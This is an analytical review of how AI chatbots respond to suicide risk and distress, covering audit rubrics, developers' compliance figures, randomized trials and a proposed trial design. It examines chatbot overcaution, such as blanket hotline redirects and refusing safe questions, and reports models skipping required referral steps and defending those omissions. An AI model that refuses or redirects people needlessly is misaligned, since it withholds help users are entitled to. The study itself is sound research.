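In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange correlated at only 0.41, slightly lower than the 0.49 between a clinician and the judge. The clinicians were not necessarily mental health specialists. Of the 11 who disclosed a specialty, nine were family or general medical doctors, according to the study's supplementary tables.

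Even perfect agreement among raters would not show that their ratings predict real outcomes. Patients would still have died if cardiologists had agreed on every heart trace that the drugs had suppressed the extra beats.

### Missed and needless referrals

A rubric that penalizes only one kind of error can miss half of the problem. Suppose 100 people write to a chatbot. Twenty are at risk and need a referral, and the other 80 are sad or worried and want to talk. Chatbot A gives all 100 a crisis number and stops. Chatbot B talks with nearly everyone, but it fails to give the number to two people at risk and needlessly redirects four who are not.

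| Illustrative result | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk who got the number | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| People not at risk who got a needless redirect | 80 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Score if only missed referrals count | 100% | 90% |
| Score if both errors count equally | 20% | 94% |

A developer who relied on the one-sided score would choose Chatbot A. Counting both errors equally may also be wrong, since failing someone at risk is far worse than annoying someone who isn't. But Chatbot A would be the better choice only if a missed referral were more than 38 times as bad as a needless redirect.

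The audits fall between these extremes:

| Audit | Does it include people who are not at risk? | Does a needless referral lower the score? |
|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | Yes, 10 of 100 personas | Slightly |
| K-Bench | Yes, 40 of 200 simulated people | Possibly, under "proportionate guidance" toward support |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Only in a separate control experiment | Not directly |
| DistressBench | No, every conversation simulates a crisis | Hardly ever, as every user needs support |
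| SAFE-Teen | Yes, some scenarios concern everyday health or relationships | Unclear; the reported failures are harmful help and missed or late responses |

VERA-MH rates a failure to give crisis resources to someone who needs them as "high potential for harm", but rates seeing risk where there is none as only "suboptimal". After such a false alarm, the other four dimensions count as "not relevant", so even a very abrupt redirect gets the chatbot only that one "suboptimal" rating. VERA-MH does discourage bare redirects of people at risk, because a chatbot that gives them a hotline number without asking about their safety gets the worst rating for failing to confirm the risk. But a chatbot that asked everyone about suicide and then gave everyone the number would be penalized only slightly.

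Weilnhammer and colleagues asked their judge to score "overrefusal" but left it out of the 13 dimensions they used to measure mental health risk. K-Bench might penalize needless referrals, but outsiders can't check because the team keeps the full rubric private to stop developers from training for the test.

Mock and colleagues' results show how a rubric can assume the answer to an open question. Some chatbots write out their reasoning before replying. In 6% of the cases the researchers checked, this reasoning showed that the chatbot had noticed a risk but decided to skip or delay a step the rubric required, nearly always because the teenager had already refused help. The judge failed 68% of these replies. These failures show only that the chatbots departed from the rubric, because it is still unknown how much a chatbot should persist after a teenager refuses help. The rubric's standard may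 be right for a 14-year-old in danger.

Rein and colleagues faced the same question. They showed models one of their own replies that had missed a criterion, next to a reply that met it. The models could usually tell which reply met the criterion if they had read the criterion, but otherwise they usually thought their own reply was better. For missed referral steps, 39.4% of the models' explanations explicitly defended leaving the step out. Rein and colleagues say their experiment can't settle whether the models or the clinicians were right.

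An older, simpler test does detect excessive caution, because it includes questions that chatbots should answer. In a study by the research institute RAND, McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025) reports that clinicians had sorted the questions into five levels of risk. The researchers recorded whether each chatbot answered directly and, if not, whether it suggested help or gave a hotline number. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*, none of the chatbots ever directly answered the most dangerous questions. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones, such as requests for suicide statistics, but Gemini did so only 25% of the time. If the researchers had asked only dangerous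 questions, Gemini's caution would have looked like a strength. However, the test covers requests for information, which is not what most people want when they confide in a chatbot about despair.

### Developers' own figures

Developers also report how often their chatbots follow their own policies. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that this cut "non-ideal" replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25%. That October, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI announced that an update had brought a further 65% to 80% reduction in replies that fell short of its desired behavior. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of test replies that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and from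 27% to 92% for psychosis.

The failing share fell by about 61% for suicide (from 23% to 9%) and by 89% for psychosis (from 73% to 8%). Neither figure is within the announced range of 65% to 80%, which presumably comes from a separate measurement. We also can't work out how many bad replies remain from a percentage reduction unless we know how many there were at the start.

The larger limitation is that OpenAI measures compliance with a policy it wrote itself. The compliance rate helps check whether training worked, but it can't show whether the policy is good. If the policy required a hotline redirect for every mention of suicide, a chatbot that redirected everyone would comply perfectly. OpenAI's actual policy requires more than that, including recognizing distress and calming the conversation.

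### The case for relying on clinicians

Developers have to choose a policy even without outcome data, and clinicians' standards are arguably the best guide available. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that there are no universal guidelines for how chatbots should respond to suicide risk. They based their rubric on clinical practice guidelines, suicide prevention research, and comments from outside experts and people who have been suicidal, which is a much stronger basis than a developer's guess would have. Audits are also quick enough to finish before a model is released, while a trial that follows people for a year may not produce results until people have stopped using the chatbot it tested.

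This argument is convincing for obvious mistakes. We don't need a trial to know that a chatbot shouldn't encourage suicide or ignore someone who says they have a plan. An audit that catches such replies is worth running.

Expert ratings are weaker evidence for the choice between a supportive conversation and a hotline redirect. Clinicians developed their standards for their own work, where a therapist who learns of a suicide plan can arrange care and call the next day. Vowels and colleagues point out that a general-purpose chatbot usually can't confirm where a person is, contact local services or find out whether help arrived. Clinicians also get little feedback on what prevents suicide. Vowels and colleagues note that clinicians predict later attempts better than chance but miss many and raise many false alarms. Experts also disagree about whether to redirect. Most of the professionals interviewed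 by Tang and colleagues wanted chatbots to refer people in crisis to human care, while Kaveladze and colleagues, who include suicide prevention trainers, want the chatbot to keep talking.

Researchers could test the scores by randomly assigning people to one of two response policies, scoring the replies under each, and tracking how people fare afterward. If the higher-scoring policy also left people better off across several pairs of policies, there would be some reason to trust the scores. Vowels and colleagues write that their benchmark did not measure help-seeking or changes in symptoms, and Rein and colleagues do not claim a correlation with real harm.

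The closest evidence comes from Gould and colleagues' interviews with crisis line callers. The callers' outcomes were more clearly associated with how the counselor talked with them than with a referral. If the same is true of chatbots, a rubric that gives the most weight to crisis resources emphasizes the wrong part of the reply.

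## What randomized trials show about the benefit of supportive conversations

Unlike audits, which score a chatbot's replies, randomized trials measure how the people who talk with it fare. Much of the disagreement among trials comes from differences in what they compare. In Mexico, women who received an AI mental health app felt better for half a year than women who received no app. A British trial instead compared two kinds of conversation with GPT-4o, and found that people who discussed a personal problem were no better off two to three weeks later than people who chatted about a hobby.

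### Chatbots compared with nothing

Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, followed 1,964 Mexican women for six months. They recruited the women through Facebook and Instagram advertisements about emotional well-being. All were aged 18 to 50, had low or middle incomes and reported at least mild symptoms of anxiety or depression. A random half got free access to Mindsurf, a commercial app, and the other half got access only after the six months. Mindsurf combines an AI chatbot with a mood diary, guided exercises and self-assessments. It is based on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and take up activities that lift their mood.

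The women filled in questionnaires after one, two and six months. Those offered the app did better by 0.29 SD on average on an index of depression, anxiety, stress and well-being. Their depression scores averaged 1.6 points lower than the control group's 11.8 on the PHQ-8, a scale from 0 to 24. A score of 10 or more suggests at least moderate depression, so their average was still just above that threshold. Of the women offered the app, 50% reached that threshold, compared with 62% of the control group. Severe depression affected 10% of the control group, and access to the app reduced this share by 27%. It reduced severe anxiety by 14%. All these figures include the 13% of women who were offered the app but never downloaded it.

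The benefit lasted even as the women used the app less. In the first week, 82% of them used it, but only 36% did in the eighth week and 10% in the last. Mental health was still 0.25 SD better at six months. In a second experiment within the first, only a random half of the women with the app kept full access after three months. That half used the app for 68 more minutes in total but felt no better than the other half.

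Angelucci and colleagues think the women learned habits early and kept them up without the app. Women with access reported more breathing exercises, steadier sleep routines and more writing about their feelings. In a statistical analysis, better sleep and healthier behavior accounted for 34% to 48% of the gain in mental health. That analysis can't prove that these changes caused the gain, because people who feel better also sleep better and go out more.

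The researchers estimate that the app's benefits are worth about 400 times its cost. They put the cost at $1 a month, or $6 for the six months, and count two benefits:

- **Work.** Women with the app missed 0.078 fewer days of work a week, which adds up to about two days in six months. At Mexico's minimum wage of $17.23 a day, this is worth $35, or nearly six times the cost.
- **Health.** The share of women with at least moderate depression fell by 12 percentage points for half a year, which is 0.06 years of depression avoided per woman. The researchers multiply this by 0.396, the standard weight for moderate depression on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death), and value a year of full health at $100,000. The result is $2,376, or 396 times the cost.

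The second figure depends on generous assumptions. A woman whose score drops from 10 to 9 counts as fully relieved of moderate depression, although she will hardly notice the change. A value of $100,000 per healthy year is high in a country where a day's work at the minimum wage earns $17. If, for illustration, we count a quarter of the relief and value a healthy year at $10,000, the health benefit is about 10 times the cost. The researchers calculate that adding the cost of the extra psychotherapy the women sought, about $31 each, lowers their combined ratio from 402 to 65. With the cautious assumptions and the extra therapy, the health benefit would be about 1.6 times the cost. The app still looks worth its price, but the figure of 400 is a poor measure of how much better the women felt.

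Two smaller trials also used a waiting list for comparison. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression scores among the depressed participants had fallen 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list, an effect of 3.5 points. Angelucci and colleagues cite a smaller effect for Therabot, 1.5 points, which is close to their own result.

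Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave a random half of 486 American students an app called Flourish for six weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. The app's chatbot talks briefly with users about their mood and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. Students with the app ended up reporting more positive feelings than the waiting-list group (a difference of 0.33 standard deviations) and somewhat less loneliness. The groups did not differ in depression, anxiety or stress, but the researchers had not selected students for distress, so many had few symptoms that could improve. Most of the positive results were only just statistically significant. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares.

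### Chatbots compared with another conversation

Comparing chatbot users with people on a waiting list shows how much the chatbot helps compared with carrying on as usual, but not which part of the experience helped. To find out whether talking about a problem matters, researchers need a comparison group that talks about something else.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 2,302 adults who roughly matched the British population. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, which had instructions to give advice. The rest talked with GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, 75% of the advice group said they had followed the advice. The chatbot had also given the hobby group suggestions, and 60% of that group said they had followed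 them.

Following the advice left people no better off than the hobby group. Right after the conversation, the advice group scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about a problem. At the follow-up, the two groups had similar scores, and both were roughly back where they had started. People who had followed the advice reported feeling better than those who had not, but this was equally true in the hobby group. People who act on suggestions may simply be more ready to change something in their lives.

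*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested a longer exposure. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked with a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", from a cold assistant to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to form a bond. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or British politics.

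The warmer versions improved people's mood a little after each conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. At the end, emotional health was the same with warm and cold versions, with a margin of error of 0.05 SD either way. People who had discussed emotional topics were very slightly worse off (0.06 SD) than those who had discussed politics. A separate group of 1,506 people, who talked with the AI only once at the start of the month, suggests that the emotional conversations didn't harm people but failed to help them as the political ones did. Compared with this group, people had the same emotional health after a month of emotional conversations and were 0.09 SD better off after a month of political ones. However, Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the month-long study and the single conversation.

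Comparing warm and cold versions of a chatbot tests its manner more than the support it gives, since a chatbot can listen, ask questions and suggest a next step without claiming to have feelings. The result gives developers little reason to expect that more warmth will make people healthier, but the content of a reply may still matter.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant, an untrained stranger. About two-thirds chose the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone a partner for a five-minute chat, regardless of their choice. Among the 944 people analyzed, those who had chosen the AI and got it rated the conversation as more empathic and enjoyable than people who talked with a human did.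 Those who had chosen a human but got the AI rated it no higher on these measures than people who talked with a human did, although they were more satisfied. Participants gave their ratings minutes after the chat, so the experiments don't show whether anyone was better off later.

### One trial with both comparators

In *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with at least mild depression or anxiety to one of four groups for 28 days. One group used Nancy, a chatbot built on a language model specialized in counseling. The second used ChatGPT, the third received an e-book about mental health, and the fourth was put on a waiting list.

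Zhu and colleagues report how Nancy compared with each alternative. Subtracting these differences gives the position of every group relative to the waiting list:

| Group | Depression score compared with the waiting list (PHQ-9, 0 to 27) | Anxiety score compared with the waiting list (GAD-7, 0 to 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Nancy | 2.95 lower | 1.90 lower |
| ChatGPT | 0.82 lower | 0.32 lower |
| E-book | 2.86 higher | 1.45 higher |

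ChatGPT's 0.82-point advantage could easily be due to chance, since the margins of error around the published differences are about 1.5 points either way. Nancy's 2.13-point advantage over ChatGPT is too large to be easily explained by chance. Strangely, the e-book's readers ended up almost 3 points more depressed than people who got nothing, though a book about mental health should do little harm.

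### What the two kinds of comparison imply together

A chatbot's advantage over nothing is the sum of two parts:

support − nothing = (support − other conversation) + (other conversation − nothing)

Waiting-list trials compare supportive chatbot conversations with no conversations, while trials such as the one by Luettgau and colleagues compare them with chatbot conversations about a hobby. If the benefit is about 0.29 SD in the first comparison, as in Mexico, and about zero in the second, as in Britain, then nearly all of it must come from having any friendly conversation with a chatbot, even one about a hobby.

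Two results contradict this conclusion. In the trial by Zhu and colleagues, both parts come from the same people over the same month. Nancy's 2.95 points split into 2.13 over ChatGPT and 0.82 for ChatGPT over waiting, so a general chatbot delivered less than a third of the benefit. And in the study by Kirk and colleagues, a month of emotional conversations did no more for people than a single one had. The sum works only if the trials involve similar people, chatbots and amounts of use, and they don't:

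| Chatbot | Participants | Time with the chatbot | Compared with | Lasting difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindsurf | Distressed women | About 4 hours over six months | No app | 0.25 SD better |
| Therabot | Adults with clinical symptoms | Four weeks | Waiting list | 3.5 points less depression |
| Flourish | Students in general | Six weeks | Waiting list | 0.33 SD more positive feeling, no change in depression |
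| GPT-4o | Adults in general | 20 minutes | Talk about hobbies | None |
| Llama | Adults in general | 2 to 3 hours over four weeks | Talk about politics | 0.06 SD worse |
| Nancy | Adults with symptoms | Four weeks | ChatGPT | 2.1 points less depression |

People who feel well have little room to improve, which could explain why the two British studies found no benefit. The Flourish results support this, because students in general showed no drop in depression even compared with a waiting list. In Mexico, the gain was 0.21 SD for women who started with mild distress, 0.42 SD with moderate distress and 0.28 SD with severe distress. The gain did not rise steadily with distress, but all these women were distressed to some degree. Distress also does not guarantee a clear benefit, since everyone in the trial by Zhu and colleagues had symptoms and ChatGPT still barely did better than waiting.

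**Specialization.** Every chatbot that clearly beat a waiting list was built for mental health or well-being, and the two that showed no lasting benefit were general models. Nancy's advantage over ChatGPT is the only direct evidence that specialization causes the difference. Participants rated the two almost equally empathic (35.5 for Nancy and 34.9 for ChatGPT), so Nancy probably did not help more by seeming kinder. This also suggests that empathy ratings, which many studies rely on, are a poor guide to whether symptoms will improve.

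Specialized products usually offer structured exercises as well as conversation, and none of the trials separated their effects. If the exercises produce most of the benefit, the trials are better evidence about CBT on a phone than about a chatbot that listens to someone who has lost their job.

The amount of use seems to matter less than what people do with it. Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues talked with Llama for about two to three hours in total and did not benefit, though this was not far short of the four hours the Mexican women spent with Mindsurf. The extra minutes in the Mexican trial did not help either. Still, twenty minutes may be too little to have an effect that lasts for weeks.

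Taken together, the trials suggest that a structured program helps distressed people who would otherwise get nothing, by roughly 0.3 SD in the largest trial. The evidence that an ordinary conversation with a general chatbot brings lasting relief is much weaker. This is a problem for supporters of engagement, because people in distress mostly turn to general chatbots. However, these trials did not test general chatbots in the situation that a response policy addresses. Luettgau and colleagues gave people a scheduled session on a problem of their choice, but for someone who discloses a crisis at midnight, help getting through the night may matter more than a better score three weeks later.

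### Expectations

People in these trials knew whether they had received a chatbot. Those who had might report feeling better to please the researchers or because they believed they were getting help, and those who hadn't might report feeling worse out of disappointment. These effects would exaggerate a chatbot's benefit when it is compared with a waiting list, but much less when it is compared with another conversation. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out this bias.

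To test whether women were giving answers to please the researchers, Angelucci and colleagues told a random subset what the study was meant to show. This did not increase the app's measured effect, and women who tended to give socially approved answers did not show larger effects either. The app also increased sleep by about 10 minutes a night, calculated from the times women said they went to bed and got up. Performance on two timed tasks, which are harder to fake, did not improve overall. These checks make it unlikely that politeness produced the whole result. They do less to rule out an effect of hope, since a woman who believes that an app is helping her may really feel better.

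Disappointment is harder to test. In Mexico, the control group's average depression score fell from 12.3 after one month to 11.2 after six, so the wait did not make those women steadily worse. In the trial by Zhu and colleagues, people who received an e-book did worse than people who received nothing. Disappointment at getting nothing cannot explain that result, though people who had hoped for a chatbot may have resented getting a book. The gap between these two groups was almost 3 points, about as large as Nancy's whole advantage over the waiting list. Because that gap is unexplained, the rest of the trial should be read with caution.

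The experiments by Shi and colleagues give the most direct evidence of how much expectations matter. People who had chosen the AI felt more empathy from it than people who had not, even though a language model rated its replies as equally empathic in both cases. Volunteers for a chatbot trial are likely to be open to chatbots, so their results may not carry over to people who wanted a human and could not find one.

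Whether the effects of participants' expectations count as an error depends on the question. Researchers who want to learn whether CBT exercises work need to remove those effects. A developer choosing a response policy should keep some of them, because people who confide in a chatbot outside a trial also hope that it will help. The developer may even want to measure disappointment, since a person whom a chatbot turns away can be disappointed too. But people on a waiting list have been promised access later and have not just disclosed something painful, so comparing against a waiting list probably captures little of the hurt that a refusal can cause.

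### Whether chatbots replace human help

In the Mexican trial, access to the app made women more likely to see a psychologist or other therapist. Sophie Rottenberg's mother feared the opposite effect, that ChatGPT had replaced human help. In the control group, 15% of women had seen a therapist in the previous month, and access to the app raised this share by about 5 percentage points, or 35%. The increase was larger at six months than at one, and it occurred almost entirely among women who had started with moderate or severe distress. The extra therapy explained at most 5% of the app's benefit to mental health.

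Angelucci and colleagues suggest that milder symptoms made it easier to arrange and attend therapy. Women who began the trial in severe distress also became more likely to know how to find a psychologist and make an appointment. But nearly a third of participants had already seen a therapist in the year before the trial, so many of them were closer to starting therapy than someone who has never sought help.

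Other experiments point toward replacement, but they measured preferences rather than behavior. Shi and colleagues found that after a single five-minute chat with an AI, 70% of participants said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had chatted with a human. In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked with ChatGPT daily, and their preferences shifted from humans toward AI only when the conversations were personal. Kirk and colleagues found that warmer versions of Llama made people sadder to stop talking with the AI and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, even though they enjoyed the conversations less.

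These findings are compatible, since a person may prefer a chatbot to a stranger and still book an appointment with a psychologist. The products also differ. Mindsurf's chatbot sticks to mental health and can point users to outside care, while a general chatbot will talk about anything for as long as the user likes. The Mexican result is good evidence that AI support need not displace therapists, but it doesn't show that companion-like chatbots have no effect on friendships and families.

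### People at risk of suicide

No trial described here compared a supportive conversation with a refusal or a hotline redirect. A waiting list is the closest substitute, because most people who receive a crisis number seem not to call it. But most participants in these trials were not the kind of people who receive crisis numbers.

The Therabot trial excluded people who were actively suicidal. Angelucci and colleagues list no such exclusion, and 10% of their control group was severely depressed, so some participants probably had suicidal thoughts. Their data could not show this because they used the PHQ-8, which omits the nine-question PHQ-9's question about thoughts of death or self-harm. Luettgau and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues recruited from the general public and set no limit on suicide risk, but they also used short scales without that question. Zhu and colleagues used all nine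 questions but report only the total score, not the answers to that question.

An average score can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose Mindsurf had made five of the 983 women with access worse by 10 points each. The group's average would have risen by only 0.05 points, too little to notice next to the overall improvement of 1.6. The average also wouldn't show whether one of those five women had attempted suicide.

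Angelucci and colleagues looked at severe cases as well as the average and found 27 fewer cases of severe depression per 1,000 women with the app, which they regard as reassuring about safety. It is reassuring about the net effect, but the result would be the same if the app had prevented severe depression in 60 of every 1,000 women and caused it in 33 others.

Luettgau and colleagues found that between 6% and 8% of people in each group had developed clinically relevant symptoms or worsened noticeably by the follow-up, with no difference between groups. This is some evidence that discussing a personal problem with a chatbot is no riskier than discussing a hobby with one. Every group talked with a chatbot, so the result doesn't show whether doing so raises or lowers the risk.

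The worst outcomes are also the most likely to be missing from the data. In Mexico, 18% of participants did not complete the six-month survey, and someone in a crisis has little reason to fill in a questionnaire. Even if everyone had responded, deaths would be too rare to compare. At the world average rate, a group of 1,964 people would have about 0.09 suicides in six months. A later section calculates how large a trial would need to be to compare them.

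The trials also had more safeguards than many people have when they use a chatbot at home. Mindsurf's developer has professionals review samples of conversations, and its chatbot directs users who mention self-harm to helplines or an emergency contact. Luettgau and colleagues used a filter to replace potentially harmful advice before participants saw it. Without the filter, 22 of their 2,302 participants would have received at least one such message in a 20-minute conversation.

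## Testing a refusal or redirect policy in a trial

A trial of access to a chatbot measures the average effect of everything the chatbot does over weeks or months. Crisis replies are a small part of that, so a developer cannot use the result to decide how the chatbot should reply to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts. Suppose an app lifts the mood of 990 users in every 1,000 and turns away the other ten when they mention suicide. The app would probably do better than a waiting list, and the developer could cite that result to defend its crisis policy, even though the trial did not test the policy.

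To compare replies, researchers have to give everyone the chatbot and randomize how it answers. Kirk and colleagues randomized how warmly a Llama model behaved, but not how it responded to a crisis.

### Ways to randomize a reply

In the simplest design, researchers assign each user to one response policy for a year. The chatbot follows that policy whenever the user discloses suicidal thoughts, so researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the policy.

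In a micro-randomized trial, researchers randomize each person many times. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) describes one in a psychotherapy class, where students practiced with an AI simulation. After each session that a student chose to start, the software randomly assigned one of four review activities. A chatbot could choose at random between a redirect and a supportive conversation each time someone discloses suicidal thoughts. This design gives researchers many comparisons per person and suits short-term outcomes, such as whether the person opens the crisis link or feels calmer an hour later. Researchers can't attribute a suicide attempt six months later to either reply, because by then most people will have received both. The trial could also do harm, since someone the chatbot has comforted before may be especially hurt when it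 redirects them.

Sometimes a developer only needs to know that one reply is not worse than another. For example, users may clearly prefer a supportive conversation to a redirect, but it may be unclear whether the conversation leads to more suicide attempts. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide beforehand on a margin, the largest increase in harm they would tolerate, and then test whether the data rule out a larger increase. *Pharmacological and Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Non-Suicidal Self-Injury* lists a trial by McMain and colleagues (2022) that assigned 240 adults with borderline personality disorder to six or twelve months of therapy and found that the shorter course was not inferior at reducing self-injury. Choosing the margin is partly an ethical decision. If 3% of people would attempt suicide after a redirect, allowing a one-quarter increase means tolerating up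 to 7.5 more attempts per 1,000 people.

If withholding a reply from anyone seems wrong, researchers can randomize an invitation instead. Everyone can keep talking after they see the crisis number, but a random half also get a message encouraging them to. Suppose 60% of the invited people keep talking and 40% of the others do. The invitation has then changed what 20% of people do, and dividing the difference in average outcomes between the two groups by 0.2 estimates the effect of the continued conversation on those people. The estimate is right only if the invitation doesn't make anyone stop who would otherwise have kept talking, and if it affects outcomes only by getting people to continue. A kind message might comfort someone who then closes the chat, and that comfort would be wrongly counted as an effect of the conversation.

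### A hotline card with and without a conversation

The comparison that matters most for response policy is between a hotline card alone and the same card followed by a supportive conversation. Both groups need the card, because California's law on companion chatbots has required such a referral since January 2026. A trial could look like this:

| Part of the trial | Specification |
|---|---|
| Eligible | Adults in one country who agreed in advance to take part in research, when a classifier first flags a message as disclosing suicidal thoughts |
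| Not eligible | Minors, and anyone who has just harmed themselves or is about to, who gets the chatbot's emergency response instead |
| Assignment | By chance, once per person, lasting 18 months |
| Card alone | A sentence of concern and the crisis number, which the chatbot repeats if the person returns to the subject |
| Card plus conversation | The same sentence and number, after which the chatbot asks about safety, listens, asks what makes calling hard and helps with a next step |
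| Main outcome | First suicide attempt or death by suicide within 18 months |
| Other outcomes | Contact with a crisis line within a day, distress the next day, and whether the person has told anyone |
| Analysis | Everyone counts in the group they were assigned to, whatever they did next |

The last row is needed because comparing only the people who stayed for a long conversation with those who got the card alone would undo the randomization. People who stay may be less desperate than people who close the chat, or lonelier. If someone in the card group takes the same message to another chatbot, the researchers should leave that person in the analysis, because switching is also an effect of the redirect policy.

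The developer would also have to preserve the difference between the groups for 18 months while it updates the model. This could be difficult, because *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* found that a chatbot's crisis behavior changed between consecutive versions. The trial should therefore test a written policy, with regular audits to check that each new version follows it.

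### How many people the trial needs

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. They also usually accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. If p0 is the risk with the card alone and p1 the risk with the conversation, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p0 − p1)²

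where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the 5% level and the 80% power. Suppose 3% of people would attempt suicide after the card alone and the conversation lowers that by a tenth, to 2.7%. Then

n = 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0263) / 0.003² ≈ 48,000

The same formula gives the other numbers in this table:

| Outcome and risk with the card alone | People per group to detect a 10% reduction | People per group to detect a 25% reduction |
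|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt, 3% | 48,000 | 7,100 |
| Death by suicide, 0.1% | 1.5 million | 220,000 |
| Death by suicide, 14 per 100,000 | 10.7 million | 1.6 million |

In every row, detecting a 10% reduction takes roughly 2,800 attempts or deaths across the two groups, so rarer outcomes require more participants. The 3% rate is realistic for patients who often think about suicide, as a trial described below found. The 0.1% rate is an assumption. The last row uses roughly the annual suicide rate in the United States. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* reports that about 49,000 people died by suicide there in 2023.

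A non-inferiority trial needs no fewer people unless the margin is wide. If the risk is 3% with either reply, ruling out a 10% relative increase takes about 51,000 people per group, and ruling out a 25% relative increase takes about 8,100.

These figures assume that everyone in the conversation group receives something different from the card group. Many people will read the card and leave, and for them the two policies are nearly identical. If only a fraction *f* get a different reply, the difference between the groups shrinks from *d* to *f* × *d*. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so the number of people needed grows by 1/*f*²:

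| Share who get a different reply (*f*) | Multiply the group size by | People per group if 3% would attempt suicide |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 48,000 |
| 50% | 4 | 190,000 |
| 20% | 25 | 1.2 million |
| 1% | 10,000 | 480 million |

The 20% row also applies to the invitation design, in which the message changed what one person in five did. The 1% row shows why a developer shouldn't randomize and compare all its users when hardly any of them will mention suicide. (The rule assumes that people whose replies stay the same are at the same risk as people whose replies change. If their risk is lower, the numbers grow more slowly.) The developer should instead compare only people who reach the point where the policies differ, as Jaroszewski and colleagues did on Koko by analyzing only the users whose posts suggested serious danger.

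A chatbot trial could go further and randomize people only when they write again after seeing the card, so that the analysis excludes anyone who left at that point. But the trial would then not measure any benefit of a first reply that persuades people to stay.

Trials that measure more common outcomes need far fewer people. About 3,800 people per group would be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 12% in the share who contact a crisis line. A developer could finish such a trial in days, but a policy that leads to more calls does not necessarily lead to fewer suicide attempts.

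### When an offer of help led to more self-harm

One large trial has tested whether offering low-cost online support prevents suicide attempts. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016) sets out the plan. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Sophie Rottenberg's chats for NPR, helped design the trial. Software searched health records for adults who had reported thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half the days in the previous two weeks, and randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group continued with usual care. The second was also offered care management, in which a clinician regularly checked their risk by online message and helped arrange follow-up. The third was offered online training in four skills from dialectical behavior therapy (DBT), such as paced breathing and observing a painful emotion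 without judging it, with encouragement from a coach.

There were good reasons to expect the training to work. Full DBT, a much longer treatment, had reduced risk among people who had recently attempted suicide, and people who had been suicidal themselves helped design the online version.

*Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (JAMA, 2022) reports results for 18,644 of the 18,882 patients randomized at four US health systems. Over 18 months, 206 of the 6,227 people offered skills training harmed themselves or died by suicide, compared with 162 of the 6,187 in usual care. The rate was 29% higher in the group offered training (margin of error 2% to 64%). Offering care management made no clear difference (172 of 6,230).

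There is some evidence of harm, but it is not overwhelming. The lower end of the range is close to no effect, and the increase in the most severe self-harm, which led to hospital or death, could have been due to chance. The researchers counted self-harm from medical records, so training that encouraged people to seek treatment for an injury would also have raised the count. A chatbot trial would have the same problem, because a good conversation may persuade someone to go to the hospital after an attempt they would otherwise have hidden.

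Only 39% of those offered the training took part, and SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* notes that all the patients had access to specialist mental health care, which many chatbot users lack. Simon and colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric News (2022), cautioned that the findings are not evidence against systematic efforts to address suicide risk. They tested two low-intensity programs, and a conversation with a chatbot differs from both. But many chatbots offer breathing and grounding exercises to people in crisis, for much the same reasons.

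Nobody could have found this harm without a comparison group. It amounted to 44 more people out of about 6,200, spread across four health systems, in a population where many people harm themselves anyway. Simon and colleagues had written in their plan that reviewing individual suicide attempts could not show whether the program caused them. If the health systems had introduced the training without a trial, staff would have seen grateful patients and had no reason to stop offering it.

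Even this trial was too small to detect a 10% effect. Its planners designed it to detect a 25% reduction because health system leaders told them a smaller benefit would probably not justify a new program. The result for care management is compatible with effects from a 16% reduction to a 37% increase. Changing a chatbot's reply costs far less than hiring care managers, so much smaller effects would matter to a developer, but detecting them would require a much larger trial.

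### Finding enough people and following them

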